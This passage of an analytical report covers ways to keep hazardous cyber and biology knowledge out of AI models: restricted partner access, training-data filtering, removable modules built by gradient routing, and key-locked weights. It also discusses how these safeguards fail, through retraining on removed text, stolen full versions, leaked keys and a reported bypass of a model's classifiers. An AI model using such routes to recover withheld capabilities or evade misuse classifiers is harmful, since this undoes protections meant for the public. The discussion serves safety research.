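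Comparing 10,000 flaws with a handful of incidents does not show that defenders are winning. Nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have discovered, so a flaw found by a partner cannot be counted as an attack prevented. The public record also understates misuse, because successful intruders try to stay hidden. The figures do show that Mythos Preview helped defenders on a large scale within weeks, which is more than anyone could demonstrate for the bird flu papers after fourteen years.

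### The case for a head start

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that test software automatically. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for making software safer. A defender who fixes a flaw before releasing a program removes it for good.

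In the short run, attackers could benefit more than defenders, because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix and wait for users to install it. So Anthropic wanted defenders to have the strongest model first. It argued that other companies would soon build equally capable models, and that the most important software should be more secure before they did.

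One reply is that the head start is short. The Decoder reported that the AI Security Institute thought similar models were probably not far behind Mythos Preview. By July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on a widely used index of general ability. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported that another Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, claimed to have matched Anthropic's tools. It also cited a newspaper report that Chinese models had equalled Anthropic's on particular cybersecurity tests. The company's claim and a few test results don't prove that Chinese models are as good as Anthropic's overall.

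Anthropic itself shortened the partners' head start by releasing Opus 5 to the public on 24 July, 108 days after announcing Glasswing. That is only slightly longer than the 90 days that maintainers normally get to fix a single flaw. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, by Anthropic's own measurements. Partners still have some advantage because Anthropic has continued to improve the restricted model. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cybersecurity tests.

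The other reply is that access spreads beyond the people it was granted to. Each new partner adds staff and systems that could let the model out, and Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to about 200 in two months. Fable is a bigger risk because it is the same model as Mythos, so anyone who gets past its classifiers has most of what Anthropic gives only to vetted users. The US government evidently feared this in June. Rivals may also copy a model by training on its answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way from Fable 5, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that experts doubted this because Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks.

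A head start is temporary and incomplete, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a few months. The head start was much less useful to volunteers who couldn't keep up with the reports, and of no direct use to organisations outside the programme. Even access for Europe "took a standoff to arrange", according to The Next Web. The benefit depends on how quickly people can fix flaws, so money and staff for maintainers may now do more good than another few weeks of exclusive access.

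The argument also applies to training data. If Anthropic had managed to keep hacking ability out of Mythos, it would have denied that ability to Mozilla and Cloudflare too, and rivals would still have caught up. Filtering out the most dangerous virology removes knowledge that few users need, but every company that writes software needs to find flaws in its code.

### Could a filter work on programming text?

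A developer could easily leave some security material out of the training data, such as published walkthroughs of exploits, collections of malicious software and practice exercises in breaking into systems. The model would then probably remember less about particular known flaws, such as the Linux ones for which Mythos Preview recalled a walkthrough. Many real attacks use old flaws that the victim never fixed, so this would help somewhat, especially with a weak open-weight model that couldn't work out the details itself.

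A strong model could probably find software flaws even if material on cyberattacks were filtered out of its training data. Filtering works best on facts that a model can't derive from anything else. A virus's behaviour, for example, depends on facts that people learned from experiments, and protein models trained without one viral family learned little about it from the others. But most of the information needed to find a flaw in a program is in the program itself. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use missing facts once these were in the prompt. A user who gives a model code to examine has supplied the relevant facts, and a model that can run the code can check its own conclusions.

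The filter can't go much further without damaging the model's main use. A security flaw is a kind of programming mistake, and a model learns about mistakes from ordinary code, its documentation and the long public record of how programmers fixed it. Removing everything that teaches a model to spot these mistakes would make it a poor programmer. Its code would also be less secure, giving attackers more flaws to find.

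Developers can detect hacking requests without having the main model practise hacking. Anthropic avoided cyber tasks when it trained Opus 5, but it trained the classifiers that guard the model on examples of harmful conversations about hacking. This division is sensible and resembles the one Anthropic uses for biological weapons. It also has the same limit, because the classifier can't determine whether the person asking is authorised to test the system.

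Leaving specialist security text out of a frontier model's training data seems to be a way to remove some shortcuts and perhaps delay the hardest exploits, but it can't replace control over who uses the model. This conclusion rests on Anthropic's account of how the ability arose and on comparisons between models that differ in many ways, so Casper and colleagues were right to call the question open. A developer could test it by training two otherwise identical coding models, one without specialist security text, and measuring how well each finds flaws, writes exploits and fixes ordinary bugs. If the filtered model fell behind only on exploits, the case for filtering would be much stronger.

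## Training on hazardous data in a removable part of the model

A developer who filters hazardous text out of a training set withholds that knowledge from all of the model's users, including the biologists and security staff who need it. Since 2024, researchers have been testing an alternative in which they train one model on all the text, steer what it learns from the hazardous text into a small set of parameters, and delete those parameters from the public version.

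### How the steering works

During ordinary training, software calculates how each of a model's parameters should change to reduce the error on the latest example, and then adjusts them all slightly. These calculated changes are called gradients. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which parameters each example can change:

1. The developer marks a small set of parameters and labels the hazardous documents.
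2. The whole model processes every document, but when a document is labelled hazardous, the software blocks or weakens changes outside the marked set.
3. After training, the developer deletes the marked parameters from the public version and can keep an intact copy for vetted users.

A developer could remove the documents labelled hazardous instead of training on them. The reason to keep them is that labels are never complete, and the marked parameters seem to also learn related material that nobody labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal activity, and that position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. The proposed explanation is that once the marked part predicts a subject well, the rest of the model has less error left to learn from.

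The team first tested the method on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, trying to remove knowledge of stories that mentioned forests or trees. Deleting the removable part removed more of this knowledge than filtering did when the team labelled only some of these stories, but filtering was the most resistant to retraining when they labelled all of them. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

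The team then tried the method on virology in a model with 700 million parameters, routing only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the marked part damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of the proxy papers on hazardous biology. A little further training on web text repaired most of the damage. After the team also retrained the model on two of the biology papers, a small, selective effect remained, with error still 0.18 above the starting level on such papers and 0.03 above it on web text.

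### What deletion removes and what it damages

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) blocked the changes more thoroughly and applied the method to biology. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, in which biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment either.

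The table gives each model's performance as the share of training lost. A loss of 95 per cent means that the model predicts the subject as well as an ordinary model would after 5 per cent of its training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
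| Train on everything, then delete the marked part | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures are gains. The filtered models spent the same total training on fewer subjects, so they learned the remaining ones better.

Shilov and colleagues correctly stress that their model knew less biology than the filtered ones at any given level of related knowledge. A developer might still prefer the narrow filter, because it removed nearly as much biology knowledge and did far less harm to knowledge of medicine and chemistry, which many users of a public model need.

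Deletion was also about as durable as filtering. To bring the model's knowledge of biology back to normal, the team had to retrain it on 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 85 million for the model trained with the narrow filter and 92 million for the one trained with the broad filter. A model treated with an unlearning method after training needed only 13 million.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four subjects and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. The models had a small module for each subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Together these subjects made up about 1 per cent of the training text. A developer can switch each module on or off separately, which gives 16 combinations from one training run.

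In the team's main test, on a model with 800 million parameters, switching off a module reduced the model's ability in that module's subject about as much as filtering the training data did. General ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model. With both methods, the gap in performance between the removed subjects and the rest widened as models grew, although the team trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

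All three papers mainly measure how well models predict text. None shows that a model with the removable part deleted would fail to help someone with a dangerous task, and Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for the standard proxy questions to give meaningful results. Roland and colleagues say nobody knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

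#### The expert version can be weak

The version for vetted users is supposed to be good at the hazardous subject, but strict separation weakens its knowledge of that subject. With the settings in the table, Shilov and colleagues' full model had lost 85 per cent of its training in biology before they deleted anything, so it would have been less useful to a vetted biologist.

Looser settings cut that loss to 30 per cent, but deletion then removed less, and the public version's loss was 88 per cent instead of 99. Roland and colleagues found the same trade-off in a test on children's stories. Letting the rest of the model learn from restricted text improved the full version but left more of the knowledge behind after deletion. In their virology test, they let the rest of the model learn from about half of the restricted text.

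### When the labels are wrong

A web-scale filter will miss some hazardous documents, so how well the method works with imperfect labels may matter more than how well it works with perfect ones. Shilov and colleagues tested this with stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the hazardous data. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from under 1 million tokens. By that measure, more than 99 per cent of the value of the unlabelled text had gone into the deleted part. The share that leaked into the rest of the model also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

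Spanish is easy to separate from another language because few sentences could belong to both. But a paper on how a virus enters cells could belong to a vaccine project or a weapons project, and the removable part of the model may not absorb weapons knowledge any more than vaccine knowledge.

Roland and colleagues ran a more realistic version on their four subjects, with half of all labels missing. After deletion, their model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model given 60 per cent of the training. The filtered model did as well as one given 85 per cent, so deletion had a clear advantage. The 60 per cent figure does not mean that the model kept 60 per cent of its virology, because much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and scientific style, which the model learns elsewhere.

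Filtering can also work when labels are poor. Rathi and Radford found that a developer with a weak classifier can compensate by setting it to remove more text, and that this can be highly effective with enough pretraining. However, it also removes more harmless text, and removable parts look most useful where that loss is too great.

### Three ways to get two versions

A developer who wants a public version and a restricted one could also train two separate models, or train one model on filtered data and then teach a copy the removed material. The copy can store the new knowledge throughout its weights or in a small add-on. Roland and colleagues compared these options for five versions, one with none of the restricted subjects and four with one subject each.

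| Method | Training compute | Models to keep in service | Where the restricted knowledge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training runs | Five times an ordinary run | Five | In the restricted models |
| Filter, then retrain full copies | About one run | Five | In the restricted copies |
| Filter, then train add-ons | About one run | One, plus add-ons | In the add-ons |
| Removable modules | About one run | One, with modules | In the modules |

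With correct labels, the add-ons worked about as well as the modules. They are also simpler, since the developer trains the main model in the normal way. The modules did better when labels were missing and when the team switched on several subjects at once. Roland and colleagues concede that testing with small amounts of restricted text may have favoured the add-ons, which might not hold enough information for a large subject.

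*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* showed that retraining a filtered model can take little compute. This makes filtering less reliable as a protection for public weights, but it also makes it easier for a developer to produce an expert version.

#### If someone steals the full version

Deleting a module from the public model does not protect the full version, which still contains it. Anyone who steals the full version gets the restricted knowledge, whichever method the developer used.

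Separate models and removable modules differ in how many machines must hold the restricted knowledge. A developer with separate models can keep the restricted one on a few well-guarded machines. Much of the saving from modules comes from serving everyone with one model, but this puts the restricted knowledge on the same machines as the public service. The developer could remove the modules from most machines, but would then be running two models and would lose much of that saving.

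Someone who steals only the public version has to teach it the missing subject, as with any filtered model. Roland and colleagues allowed their simulated attacker about half a million tokens per subject. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens against their filtered models, so the modules have been tested against a much weaker attack.

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make the full version safe to publish. Their weights contain both versions, and a secret key turns the public version into the restricted one by rearranging about 5 per cent of the parameters. The method added roughly 5 per cent to the cost of pretraining. In a model with 180 million parameters, the restricted version recalled all 400 invented biographies it had been taught, while the public version recalled none.

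A thief would then target the key, which is far smaller than a model and easier to leak. Anyone who had already downloaded the weights could use a leaked key, and the developer could not change those copies to require a new one. El Feghali and colleagues report that the method resists fine-tuning and the leak of part of a key, but a leak of the whole key would unlock everything it protects at once.

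### The dispute over closed models

Developers of closed models have less reason to use these methods because they can leave the knowledge in the model and use classifiers to prevent its misuse. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has publicly explained why the company did not think filtering was the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only directly weapons-related text had a fairly small effect. Removing more gave mixed results, and he thought effective filtering would probably mean losing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research online.

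His account is compatible with Anthropic's filtering experiment, in which Chen and colleagues measured only a small drop in test scores. O'Brien had been more hopeful about that experiment in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, where he called its results similar to his own team's and wanted researchers to put much more work into pretraining.

In a forum debate about Wei's explanation, O'Brien asked how precise the filters were, how much harmless knowledge the models lost, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. Wei had not given these details. O'Brien said that adding more general biology had prevented most of the loss in his own experiments, though his team's published measure of that loss left out virology.

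He also questioned who needs the knowledge. If detailed virology is useful to a small number of scientists and the danger comes from the general public, more than 99 per cent of users could have a filtered model, and registered biologists could have a copy retrained on the removed text. This would answer much of Wei's objection about science, though not for students or independent researchers who can't pass the checks. The plan assumes a clean boundary between the biology that is removed and the biology that is kept, and the damage to medicine and chemistry in the Wikipedia experiment suggests that there isn't one.

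Another participant argued that even a perfect filter would not be enough, because a model with a search tool could look up what it was missing. In this view, the developer would need to monitor conversations anyway, and if the monitoring worked, the filter would be unnecessary. This argument is persuasive only if monitoring is reliable, which it was not when someone got past Fable 5's classifiers. A public version without the knowledge would have limited the damage to what the model could find and work out itself.

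For a closed model, keeping hazardous knowledge in a removable part adds a second layer of protection against jailbreaks. It does little against theft, since the company still has to store the full version somewhere. An open-weight developer benefits more because it can delete that part before release and doesn't need to keep the full version at all.

### Nobody has tested the removable part as a detector

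Cloud and colleagues suggested that a developer could watch the marked part while the model runs and treat strong activity as a sign that the model is using the restricted ability. They did not test this, and none of the later papers reports a test.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the removable part might work for recognising a subject. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text called for much larger changes to the marked parameters than English text did, even when the Spanish was unlabelled. Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module mostly harmed predictions of a small number of specialist words. But routine and dangerous questions about viruses would probably both activate a virology module.

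A convincing test would compare two detectors on routine and dangerous requests from the same field. One would read the removable part of the model, and the other would be an ordinary probe on a model trained normally on the same text. If the first caught more dangerous requests at the same rate of false alarms, isolating the knowledge would have helped. Researchers could then delete the removable part, fit a new probe to what remained and repeat the test. Any drop in accuracy beyond the general damage from deletion would indicate how much recognition depends on having learned the hazardous material.
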